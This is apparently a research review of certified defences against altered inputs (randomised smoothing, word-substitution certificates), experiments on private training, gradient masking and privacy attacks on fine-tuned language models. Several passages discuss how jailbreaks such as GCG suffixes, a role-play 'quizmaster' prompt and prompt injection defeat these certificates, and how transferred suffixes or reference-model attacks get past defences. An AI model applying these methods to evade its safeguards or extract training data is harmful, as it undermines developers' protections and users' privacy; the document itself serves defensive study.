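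The amount of noise needed depends on how large an attack the developer wants to withstand and on how much the layers before the noise can magnify it. For a given amount of noise, doubling the size of the attack doubles ε, again by group privacy. The layers after the noise can have any structure because they are post-processing.

The guarantee comes from adding noise when the model makes predictions. Training with noise teaches the model to answer correctly despite it. Lecuyer and colleagues note that a developer could in theory leave the noise out of training, but they found that this reduced certified accuracy (the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a proof of robustness) to nearly zero. A language model trained with embedding noise but used without it does not have this guarantee, however well it performs in tests.

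The amount of noise also matters. Lecuyer and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of some earlier randomised defences to noise that was too weak given how much the network could magnify a change to its input. PixelDP achieved 60% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of length up to 0.1, while ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points. Certifying a prediction typically took 300 noisy runs and 42 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

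Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible radius for Gaussian noise without using differential privacy. Their method is randomised smoothing with noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If a noisy copy receives the most common label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, no change shorter than

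R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 0.64. For the same values, PixelDP's condition proves a radius of only about 0.2, even with the most favourable ε and δ.

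The proof is based on the most easily fooled classifier with the same pA and pB. With two labels, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28σ away, or 0.64 when σ = 0.5. A change shorter than this leaves more than half of the copies on the correct side, but a longer one would fool this classifier, so no proof that uses only pA and pB can give a larger radius.

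The certified change is much smaller than the noise. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, which is about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. A radius of 1 covers an attacker changing one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by eight levels each. More noise extends the guarantee to larger radii but makes more images unrecognisable. Without an attack, accuracy was 67% for the model chosen for radius 0.5 and 44% for the one chosen for radius 3.

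### Certificates for changed words

WordDP, introduced in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021), closely follows PixelDP but applies to text, where the natural unit of change is the word. It treats a sentence as the database and its words as the records, as *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) explains. The proof in the WordDP paper's appendix applies the e^ε inequality to two versions of the input, X and X′. *A Neighbourhood-Aware Differential Privacy Mechanism for Static Word Embeddings* (2023) notes that WordDP does not aim to protect training data, so the words "differential privacy" in a paper's title don't show whether it guarantees privacy or robustness.

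*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies text classifiers against an attacker who may replace any or all of the words with synonyms from a fixed table. The method randomly replaces every word with one from a set of up to a hundred related words, classifies many such versions, and takes the majority answer. The sets for "lovely" and "delightful" may be nearly the same, so if the attacker changes one word to the other, the random replacement usually hides the change.

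If the attacker changes ten words and each pair of sets overlaps by 98%, the chance of hiding all ten changes is 0.98^10, or 82%. At worst, the attack then moves 18 percentage points from the leading label to the runner-up, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 37 points. When a word's whole network of synonyms fits into its set, those synonyms all have the same set, and swapping them doesn't change the distribution of random versions. This is how the method can certify long reviews in which every word may change.

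Certified accuracy therefore depends on the size of the sets. With a small neural network on film reviews, sets of up to 20 words gave 65.6% certified accuracy and sets of up to 100 gave 81.2%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. With sets of up to 1,000 words, certified accuracy fell to 65.1% because the replacements destroyed too much of the reviews' meaning.

For BERT, a small language model from 2018, Ye and colleagues report 87.35% certified accuracy on the same task. Without the defence, one word-substitution attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. The certified figure holds for every attack that takes its substitutions from the table. Results vary with the data, and the small network reached only 24.9% on Amazon product reviews. The researchers leave substitutions from outside the table to future work.

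*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends certificates to four kinds of edit: synonym replacement, word reordering, insertion and deletion. Each has its own kind of noise and its own radius. For reordering, the radius limits the total distance that words move. Moving the last word of a fifty-word text to the front gives a total of 98, because that word moves 49 places and the other 49 words move one place each. For insertion, the method shuffles the words and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives the radius for the embeddings.

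Across three datasets and two kinds of model, the best noise settings gave an average certified accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 91.2% ordinary accuracy for undefended models. The average alone doesn't show how large an edit the certificates cover. Zhang and colleagues found that certified accuracy declines as this size, called the radius, grows, and then drops abruptly to zero.

For Gaussian noise, the sudden drop comes from the sampling. The experiments used 100,000 noisy copies and required 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy receives the same label, that sample only proves that the label's true probability is at least about 99.993%, which limits the radius R to 3.8σ. With the strongest embedding noise used for BERT, σ = 1.5, R can be at most 5.7. The guarantee covers an attack only if the total change to the embeddings is within that distance, however many words the attacker inserts.

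*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to a much larger language model, ChatGPT-3.5, without access to its parameters. A language model first ranks the words of a text by importance and drops the least important. The method then creates 1,000 variants, each keeping a random selection of the remaining words and replacing the others with synonyms. It discards variants whose meaning strays too far and returns the majority answer to the rest.

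The certificate depends on how often a variant keeps none of the words that the attacker changed. If a text has n words, the attacker changes d and each variant keeps s, the probability is

C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With 20 words, of which the variant keeps five and the attacker has changed two, this is about 55%. In the other 45% of variants, the worst case is that the attack changes every answer. The leading answer then needs a lead of about 90 points, such as 95% against 5%, to be safe. With three changed words, the probability falls to 40%, and even a unanimous vote is not enough in the worst case.

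CluCERT gets larger radii by multiplying the 45% by a factor γ, which represents how often a retained change alters the answer. It estimates γ from the model's answers to variants of the original text, assuming that these answers are roughly independent of whether a variant retains a changed word. An attacker who picks the most influential words would violate that assumption.

The proof also assumes that an attack cannot affect a variant that keeps none of the changed words. But CluCERT chooses synonyms for the words it removes, so a changed word can still affect its own replacement. In addition, the radius counts words in the shortened text, and a change to the full text could alter which words remain after shortening. The published radii are therefore better read as estimates than as strict guarantees for the original text.

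The certified radii are small, averaging 1.58 words for sentiment classification, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for maths problems. In separate tests on the open-weight model Vicuna-7B, two attacks that make small changes to words still succeeded between 27% and 41% of the time on the sentiment and news tasks.

### Long prompts and free-form answers

Jailbreaks usually change far more than one to four words. If an attacker appends a 20-token GCG suffix to a 20-word request, and each token counts as a word, the attacker controls 20 of the 40 words. A variant that keeps five of the 40 words at random contains none of the suffix only about 2% of the time.

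Keeping fewer words does not solve the problem once the attacker controls half the text. In the worst case, a certificate of this kind requires more than half of the variants to avoid the attacker's words. When the suffix makes up half of the 40 words, a variant that keeps one word avoids the suffix exactly half the time, and one that keeps more words avoids it less often. A single original word would also tell the model very little about the request. In a prompt injection, the attacker may control nearly all of a web page.

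SmoothLLM may still stop many GCG suffixes in practice, but an attacker could search for one that survives its random changes.

The quizmaster prompt is even harder to fit into this framework, because a certificate covers only inputs close to a particular one, such as the plain request "Tell me the answers to today's crossword". A role-play in which a quizmaster reads out the solutions may share hardly any words with that request, so the request's certificate doesn't cover it. The developer could compute a separate certificate for the quizmaster prompt, but if the model complies with that prompt, the certificate would only show that it also complies with similar versions.

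Larger radii are not always desirable either. "Give me a hint for seven across" and "Give me the answer for seven across" differ by two words, but the puzzle assistant should help with the first and refuse the second. If a certificate guarantees the same decision for every two-word change to either request, the assistant must get one wrong. Synonym tables reduce this problem for classifiers by excluding most substitutions that change the meaning. For general requests, the number of changed words is a poor measure of whether the right response has changed.

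Majority voting is also harder to apply to free-form answers, because it needs the same answer to recur. Answers recur often when a sentiment classifier chooses between two labels, or when a model gives only the final number in a maths problem, as in CluCERT. Two chatbot replies, however, rarely match word for word. Even if each word of a 200-word reply independently had a 99% chance of matching a reference reply, the whole reply would match only 13% of the time.

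A developer could instead have a judge label each reply as a refusal or as compliance, and certify the majority label. This turns the task back into two-class classification. The proof then covers the judge's label, which may be wrong. The system would also have to return a reply from the majority group, because a fresh reply generated after the vote could still comply.

### Applying a proof to a real attack

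Within its stated limits, a valid certificate is stronger evidence than any test against known attacks. It holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters, knows the defence and uses a new method. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with defences that researchers judged only by experiment, many of which later failed against stronger attacks. A certificate doesn't show whether the model is robust outside those limits, and an input without a certificate may still be robust.

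Most certificates also carry a small risk of error, because they estimate probabilities from samples. Zhang and colleagues used 99.9% confidence for each text, while CluCERT used 95%, which allows up to one wrong certificate in twenty even if all its other assumptions hold. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this risk by submitting the same altered input many times or by gaining control of the random numbers. Taking more samples reduces the risk, but each answer then takes more time and computation.

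Phan and colleagues built a method for image classifiers that provides proofs of both privacy for the training data and robustness to changes in the input. It adds noise to the inputs and hidden layers and uses a training objective designed to preserve privacy. They warn against simply combining a private training method with a robust one. Robust training often creates adversarial examples from the private records, and training on those examples can reveal who was in the data unless the privacy proof accounts for them too.

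## Controlled experiments on image and text classifiers

The proofs do not show how gradient noise affects a model's resistance to altered inputs in practice. Between 2020 and 2022, three research groups trained the same image classifiers with and without DP-SGD, then attacked both versions. Their networks were tiny compared with current language models, so the results are dated, but they remain the most direct comparisons available.

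An attack on an image may change every pixel a little. Brightness values run from 0 to 1. The l∞ size of an attack is the largest change to any one value, and the l2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker alters the images within a size limit.

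Two common attacks use the input gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes it once and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back if it exceeds the limit.

### The first comparisons

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained a small network with and without differential privacy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The private network was trained with a noise multiplier of 1.3 and a clipping bound of 1, which gave an ε below 5. Its natural accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary network. Under a 40-step PGD attack of l∞ size 0.1, the private network's accuracy fell to 60.9% and the ordinary network's to 80.4%, which widened the gap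 from 2.6 points to almost 20. At size 0.3, neither network classified more than 1% of the images correctly.

The private network was also less accurate on images with non-adversarial corruption. Its average accuracy on a set of corrupted digits was 74.7%, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary network. On digits obscured by fog, its accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 91.6%. The researchers estimated that the private network's decision boundaries were about 15% closer to the test images than the ordinary network's.

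Tursynbek and colleagues then tried CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They pretrained the early layers on a related dataset and trained only the later ones privately, with σ = 1 and C = 3. Natural accuracy was 70.1% with privacy and 81.3% without. They considered this gap too large for a useful comparison of accuracy under attack, so they compared only the shape of the decision boundaries and their distance from the images. That distance was about 11% shorter for the private network.

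More noise reduced robustness on MNIST. Raising the clipping bound C also reduced it at most attack sizes, but a higher C increases the noise too. To study clipping separately, the researchers held the noise constant and varied only the bound. Networks with smaller bounds were less robust. This doesn't fully isolate clipping, because a smaller bound shortens the gradients and so makes the noise stronger relative to them.

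However, when C was 3 or more, accuracy under FGSM levelled off as the attack grew stronger, and it did so at a higher value when C was larger. Tursynbek and colleagues interpreted this to mean that private training improves robustness in this setting.

### Attacks that don't need gradients

At an l∞ size of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier can keep a high robust accuracy. If measured accuracy plateaus at a high level, the attack is probably missing changes that would fool the classifier.

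In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) again used MNIST, with two network designs, noise multipliers from 0 to 3 and clipping bounds from 1 to 10. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per model, using PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the boundary attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a model's raw scores to search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The boundary attack needs only the model's final answers. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it randomly towards the original, keeping only moves that leave the answer wrong.

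The table gives the boundary attack's success rate at l2 size 1 and the size of change at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time. A higher success rate or a smaller change means a less robust model.

| Training | Boundary attack, LeNet | Boundary attack, custom network | Carlini–Wagner change, LeNet | Carlini–Wagner change, custom network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 19.1% | 1.21 | 1.20 |
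| C = 1, no noise | 38.0% | 19.5% | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| C = 1, σ = 1.3 | 38.5% | 21.6% | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| C = 10, no noise | 41.2% | 17.0% | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| C = 10, σ = 1.3 | 57.2% | 86.9% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| C = 10, σ = 3 | 91.5% | 93.6% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Every private LeNet was less robust than the ordinary one on these two measures. The results for the custom network were less consistent. At C = 1, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed larger changes against the private version than against the ordinary one, while the boundary attack did slightly better against the private version at size 1 but worse at size 2.

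The value of ε doesn't determine robustness. The two settings with σ = 1.3 have the same privacy guarantee, but the boundary attack succeeded against the custom network 21.6% of the time at C = 1 and 86.9% at C = 10.

The learning rate probably explains much of this difference. Boenisch and colleagues kept it at 0.05 throughout, so raising C from 1 to 10 made the noise in every update ten times as large. With σ = 2, C = 10 and a batch of 250, each step adds noise of about 0.05 × 2 × 10/250 = 0.004 to every parameter. Over 12,000 steps, this noise alone would move a typical parameter by about 0.44 if nothing pulled it back, compared with 0.044 at C = 1. In support of this explanation, clipping at C = 10 barely changed the custom network's robustness until the researchers added noise.

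Boenisch and colleagues also tested transfer, that is, whether images altered to fool one model also fool another. Images built against ordinary networks fooled private ones more often than the reverse. Images built against private networks with C = 1 or 3 fooled other private networks even more often. An attacker who can't inspect a private model could therefore train a private copy and use images that fool the copy.

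### How gradient masking works

At σ = 2 or 3 and C = 10, the boundary attack fooled the custom network on 98.3% and 93.6% of images at l2 size 1. These networks looked fairly robust under PGD alone, because its success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%.

This is gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead or stall an attack although inputs that fool the model still exist. Suppose a classifier gives each digit a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct digit leads by 200 points, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1 and the loss to 0. The input gradient is then also 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. But if the lead shrinks by 400 points per unit of distance in the worst direction, a change of length 0.5 erases it. The decision boundary is still close, and an attack that uses raw scores or final answers can find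 it.

Gradients can also be misleading when they have not vanished. The loss may rise sharply right next to an image and then fall again, so a single large step along the gradient produces an image that the model still classifies correctly.

Boenisch and colleagues' measurements are consistent with both problems. At one layer of the custom network, gradients ranged from about −10 to 10 after ordinary training and from −200 to 200 after private training. A larger share of the private networks' gradients was exactly zero.

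They list several signs of masking, based on earlier work:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one that uses them.
- Images built against a similar model work better than a direct attack.
- More steps or a larger size limit don't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some images.

Boenisch and colleagues also produced masking on purpose by training three custom networks with σ = 2 and C between 5 and 7. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed larger changes to fool these networks (1.34 to 1.82) than to fool the ordinary network (1.20). But the boundary attack with changes of size 1 succeeded 81% to 95% of the time against the custom networks, compared with 19% against the ordinary one. A researcher who used only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have concluded that private training made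 the networks more robust.

Masking can occur without privacy noise. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with clipped parameter gradients. Gomes mentions no noise and does not specify whether the clipping was per-example or global-norm, so the result is not direct evidence about DP-SGD. At l∞ size 8/255, the clipped network's accuracy was 54% under FGSM, 11.5% under PGD and 41% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. An ordinary network with the same natural accuracy, 93%, scored 28%, 0% and 0%. But both networks had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks.

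The clipped network passed some of the usual checks for gradient masking. PGD lowered its accuracy more than FGSM or SPSA did, and PGD without a size limit made it misclassify every image. The main warning sign was the large gap between its accuracy under FGSM and under AutoAttack, so passing some of the checks doesn't rule out masking.

Gomes also proposed a test that needs less computation, which compares the directions of the changes found by FGSM and PGD, with a similarity of 1 meaning they are identical. The similarity was 0.12 for the clipped network and 0.72 for one trained on images altered by PGD. But it was 0.07 for an undefended network, so a low score by itself could mean either masking or no defence.

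### Pretrained features and tuned settings

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argued that poor training settings explained the earlier results. In their main experiment, they trained only the final layer of a large network on CIFAR-10, after the network had been pretrained on unlabelled photographs. They used two settings of the clipping bound and learning rate. The first came from earlier work and aimed for the highest natural accuracy. They found the second by searching for the highest robust accuracy under a small attack, and they ran this search for the ordinary model too. The table shows accuracy under PGD, with ε = 2 for the private models.

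| l2 size of attack | Private, tuned for robustness | Ordinary, tuned for robustness | Private, tuned for accuracy | Ordinary, tuned for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.7% | 94.3% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| 0.25 | 82.1% | 82.9% | 59.9% | 72.6% |
| 0.5 | 72.0% | 63.3% | 12.8% | 36.0% |
| 1.0 | 46.3% | 33.3% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

At size 0.5, the private model tuned for robustness is almost 9 points ahead of its ordinary counterpart, and the private model tuned for accuracy is 23 points behind its own. Both private models have the same ε.

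The settings differ mainly in the size of the updates. The learning rate times C limits how far one clipped gradient can move the parameters, before division by the batch size. This product was about 0.016 for the robust settings and 0.4 for the accurate ones, 25 times as much. Bu and Zhang also varied the step size directly. As it rose, the private model's natural accuracy increased from 84% to 93%, while its robust accuracy under a weak l∞ attack peaked at 81% and then fell to 27%. The ordinary model followed a similar pattern, so much of the robustness gain may come from smaller steps rather than privacy.

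The researchers searched for robust settings using attacks of size 0.25, at which the ordinary model was slightly ahead, and didn't tune either model for larger attacks. In the sweep under the weak l∞ attack, halving the ordinary model's learning rate lowered its robust accuracy by only 0.3 points. An even gentler training run might have done better against larger attacks. The researchers also didn't report an ordinary model with clipping but no noise, so this experiment can't separate the effects of clipping and noise.

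All their attacks used gradients. Accuracy under an l∞ attack of 4/255 was 69.7% with FGSM and 68.9% with PGD, so the private model doesn't show the large gap that exposed Gomes's clipped network. Both models also share their frozen layers, which limits any difference in masking to the final layer. A test with the boundary attack or with transferred images would still be useful.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered by an attack, was a better defence than private training in the experiment. Under the same l∞ attack, the ordinary model had 83.1% accuracy with adversarial training, compared with 68.9% for the private model that was tuned for robustness but not adversarially trained.

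The results were also weaker when the researchers trained a whole network. On photographs of faces, with settings not carefully tuned for robustness, the private network at ε = 2 had 47.0% accuracy under an l2 attack, compared with 66.9% for the ordinary network. Under an l∞ attack of 2/255, the accuracy of both fell to about 1%.

### The theoretical argument

Bu and Zhang also proved that a private classifier can be more robust than the one with the best natural accuracy. Their proof concerns two classes of points drawn from normal distributions with opposite centres. The positive class is K times as spread out as the negative class. The classifier adds a point's coordinates and an intercept b, and labels the point positive if the total is above zero. Training changes only b, which sets the position of the boundary.

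Suppose the data have one coordinate and the two classes have centres at −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.8. The boundary with the fewest natural errors is at −0.50, closer to the narrow class because the wide class spreads further. If an attacker can move each point by 0.1, the narrow class loses half a standard deviation of its margin and the wide class loses an eighth, so the best boundary under attack is further from the narrow class, at −0.43. Moving the boundary there reduces errors under attack from 3.1% to 2.9% but raises natural errors from 1.8% to 2.0%.

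Clipping can help keep the boundary at the robust position. In ordinary training, the wide class produces larger gradients in total, which push the boundary back towards −0.50. With a very small clipping bound, every example's gradient has the same length, so the gradients from the two classes cancel out and training can stop there.

If every gradient has the same length and the classes are the same size, the gradients cancel out at any boundary. Training can therefore stop at a robust boundary, but it won't necessarily find one. In a simulation at ε = 15, Bu and Zhang found that private training moved the intercept in the right direction. Moving it too far would make the classifier less robust at a given attack size.

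The proof analyzes clipping without the noise, because the noise averages to zero. It also fixes every weight except the intercept, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiment trained the whole final layer. The proof therefore shows that privacy and robustness can coexist, but it can't be used to predict which will improve in a deep network.

### Do the experiments conflict?

The table compares each study's main setting. For Boenisch and colleagues, the result is for LeNet at σ = 1.3 and C = 1.

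| | Tursynbek and colleagues | Boenisch and colleagues | Bu and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| Pretraining | None | None | Large network, with only the final layer trained on CIFAR-10 |
| Clipping bound | 1 | 1 to 10 | 0.25 |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| Tuning of the ordinary model | None reported | None reported | Learning rate chosen for robustness |
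| Attacks | FGSM, PGD | PGD, Carlini–Wagner, boundary attack, transfer | FGSM, PGD and variants |
| Attack size for the result below | l∞ 0.1 | l2 1 | l2 0.5 |
| Private against ordinary model | 60.9% against 80.4% accuracy | 38.5% against 27.5% attack success | 72.0% against 63.3% accuracy |

(Bu and Zhang's appendix lists a learning rate of 4 and a bound of 0.0625 for the matching l∞ model, which fits poorly with their own results for different step sizes.)

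The results are compatible if neither is read as a general law. Bu and Zhang reject the claim that private training necessarily reduces robustness, and the custom network that Boenisch and colleagues trained at C = 1 was already a partial exception to it. The evidence also rules out the claim that private training reliably increases robustness.

The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. The best evidence that tuning matters comes from Bu and Zhang's experiment, where the same network, data, ε and attack gave 72.0% or 12.8% depending on the settings. No comparable test isolates the effect of pretraining.

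Which network is more robust also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, Bu and Zhang's private network at ε = 2 was slightly less robust than the ordinary one to attacks of l2 size 0.5, with 90.3% accuracy against 93.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, their private network was more robust, with 46.1% accuracy against 25.2%.

When Bu and Zhang searched for the CIFAR-10 models with the highest natural accuracy, the models trained with DP-SGD had between 1.6% and 5.3% accuracy under an l∞ attack of 4/255, compared with 12.0% for the ordinary model. Under an l2 attack of 0.5, the DP-SGD models ranged from 28% to 36%, and the ordinary model had 31%. Developers usually tune for natural accuracy, so they have no reason to expect extra robustness from DP-SGD.

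Later work has not settled the matter. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) agrees with the earlier studies and suggests that slow convergence leaves private models with less smooth decision boundaries. As evidence, it cites a rise in what it describes as membership inference success, from 19% to 95%. These figures are success rates for the boundary attack in experiments by Boenisch and colleagues, who measured the 95% on a network they had deliberately trained to mask its gradients.

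*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves an upper bound on a two-layer network's loss under attack. The bound contains a noise term proportional to √(Td), where T is the number of training steps, so more noise weakens the guarantee. The theorem is still compatible with Bu and Zhang's measurements, because a higher bound doesn't mean that the actual loss rises.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with equal tuning and attacks that don't need gradients, though one may exist.

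### Text classifiers

In the closest experiment on text, *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations* (Xu, Feyisetan and colleagues, 2020) added noise to the words by replacing them at random, using a privacy mechanism that favours words with similar meanings. The mechanism satisfies metric differential privacy, which means that the probabilities of turning two words w and w′ into the same replacement differ by a factor of at most e^(εd), where d is the distance between the embeddings of w and w′. A small ε gives varied and often unsuitable replacements, while a very large ε leaves nearly every word unchanged.

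Their main mechanism for replacing a word selects a random number of nearby words, about twelve on average for the film-review data. It then adds noise to each candidate's distance from the original word and chooses the candidate with the smallest noisy distance. For the attack, a search program used this mechanism to generate many versions of a text, combined the ones that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right label, and repeated the process.

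The researchers compared two defences. The first added four randomly altered copies of each text to a classifier's training set, and the second trained the classifier to withstand any combination of substitutions from a fixed list. On film reviews, at log ε = 50, they report 9.9% higher accuracy under attack for the first defence (88.8% versus 80.8%). The gap was the same 8 percentage points without any attack (89.0% versus 81.0%). At an ε this large, the mechanism changes almost nothing, so the difference reflects ordinary accuracy, not resistance to attack.

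At log ε = 10, where the attack was strong, the two defences had almost the same accuracy (34.9% and 34.6%). The published results for this mechanism don't include an ordinary classifier under attack, so we can't tell from them how much either defence helped. Xu and colleagues also trained on the original reviews alongside the altered copies, so the privacy guarantee doesn't extend to the finished model.

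No published study appears to have trained a text classifier with DP-SGD and then attacked it with word substitutions. This would be straightforward to test with TextFooler, an attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). TextFooler replaces words with similar ones until a classifier makes a mistake, and it doesn't need the classifier's gradients. But it uses the classifier's confidence to choose which words to replace, so it could still work poorly if noisy training pushed most confidences to exactly 100%.

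The test would also need an ordinary classifier with the same tuning, because text classifiers are vulnerable even without privacy noise. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024), attacks succeeded 30% to 78% of the time against widely used models.

### From small changes to prompts

An l2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person would hardly notice, and the correct label stays the same. Tests on text use similar limits. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), attackers could change at most 30% of the words in news articles and 10% in other texts.

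Jailbreaks such as the quizmaster prompt are not limited to small changes in the input, so moving a classifier's boundary by 11% or 15% has little bearing on them. Even a GCG suffix is not small by the standard of these experiments, because each new token adds a whole embedding to the input.

Gradient masking is more directly relevant to prompts because GCG relies on input gradients. If noisy training masked those gradients, a language model could resist a direct GCG search but still comply when given a suffix found on another model. Researchers can check for this by running GCG on an ordinary copy of the model and on a second privately trained copy, then trying the suffixes on the original privately trained model.

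## Privacy gained and utility lost in privately fine-tuned language models

An extraction prompt works only if the model has stored something about the text the attacker wants, and DP-SGD limits how much the model can store about any one record. Tests on language models mostly confirm this protection, but models with the same ε can differ greatly in how much they reveal. These tests don't measure whether a model refuses jailbreaks.

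### How researchers measure leakage

One method is to plant a canary, an invented secret that researchers add to the training data. After training, they rank the true secret against other candidates by how likely the model finds each one. The exposure of the canary is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

With 1,000 candidates, a secret ranked first has an exposure of about 10, and one ranked 500th has an exposure of 1. If the model has not memorized the secret at all, its rank is random and the exposure averages about 1.44. A stricter test gives the model the start of a training text and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

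A membership inference attack tries only to determine whether a text was in the training set. Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random text outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect attack gives 100%.

Differential privacy limits the AUC of a membership inference attack. If an attack wrongly flags a share f of outside texts as training texts, it can correctly flag at most a share e^ε × f + δ of the training texts. A matching limit applies to the texts it doesn't flag. Leaving out δ, the highest expected AUC under both limits is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is about 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. At the values of ε that developers normally use, the guarantee therefore doesn't rule out almost perfect membership inference, and only experiments can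 show how well private training protects a model in practice.

### Attacks before and after private training

*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* tests full fine-tuning, LoRA, prefix-tuning and P-tuning. The last two freeze the model and train a small set of extra vectors. Prefix-tuning puts these vectors in front of the text at every layer, while P-tuning adds them only to the prompt's embeddings.

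For the extraction test, the researchers added about 92 copies of the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831" to a collection of Wikipedia text, making up 0.25% of the roughly 36,700 training samples. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, two models from 2019, the words before the code and measured the code's exposure among 1,000 candidates that the model had generated. In a version that was easier for the attacker, the prompt also included all but the last character of the code.

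Without privacy, full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached the maximum exposure. Private training reduced exposure sharply even at ε = 50, and smaller values of ε reduced it only a little more. The formal guarantee can't explain this protection, because by group privacy 92 copies of a sentence at ε = 50 have a combined ε of 4,600, which is too large to rule anything out. Clipping and noise evidently prevented the model from learning the repeated sentence.

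To test membership inference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 10,000 news articles. Their attack prompts the fine-tuned model to generate text, trains a reference model on that text, and compares how much each model's probability for an article changes when the wording changes slightly. The attack's AUC was 97.8% for full fine-tuning, over 80% for LoRA and around 60% for the two other methods. After private training it was about 58% for all four, and lowering ε made little further difference.

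An attacker with more information does better. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, gave the attacker a second model, trained in the same way as the target on a different part of the same data. The attack checks whether the target assigns a text a higher probability than the second model does, and compares the result with those for other texts. Against Pythia 1B, an open model from 2023, the attack's average AUC at ε = 8 was 73% to 78%, depending on the type of data. A simpler attack, which compared the target only with the public model it was fine-tuned from, had an AUC of 51% to 55%.

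The same private model can look almost perfectly protected under one attack and fairly leaky under another. Few attackers have a sample of the private data to train on, but anyone can download an open-weight base model. Marek and colleagues found that the original pretrained model was the attacker's second-best reference model, after one trained on matching data.

### Closeness to the pretraining data

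Pythia's pretraining data, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so Marek and colleagues could choose fine-tuning datasets by how closely they resembled it. The close datasets were books, code and company emails from the Pile's own sources, and the distant ones were chat conversations from SAMSum and articles from German Wikipedia. The table shows the average AUC of the stronger attack at ε = 8.

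| Fine-tuning method | Parameters trained | Distant data | Close data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | 130 million | 63% | 90% |
| LoRA | 1 million | 64% | 71% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 77% | 80% |
| Last layer only | 100 million | 87% | 70% |

The researchers conclude that private data leaks more when it resembles the pretraining data, although the pattern reversed for one of the four methods. Direct overlap with the pretraining data made almost no difference. The average AUC was 76% for book passages that Pythia had seen in pretraining and 77% for passages held back from the same source.

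The overall gap between close and distant data comes mostly from German Wikipedia, where AUC averaged 67%. SAMSum, the other distant dataset, reached 78%, slightly above the book and email data. Language may therefore explain as much of the gap as closeness does, but two distant datasets are too few to separate the effects of language and closeness.

At ε = 0.1, full fine-tuning on computer code still gave an AUC of 80%, although a valid guarantee allows an expected AUC of only about 52%, or 55% if one text replaces another. Something other than the leakage this guarantee allows must have contributed. The training texts may have differed from the comparison texts in some other way, or the training procedure may not have met the stated ε. The researchers also reported the best result from a search over attack settings, which raises the figure. The same problems could affect the results at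 ε = 8, so small differences between methods there are weak evidence that one protects privacy better.

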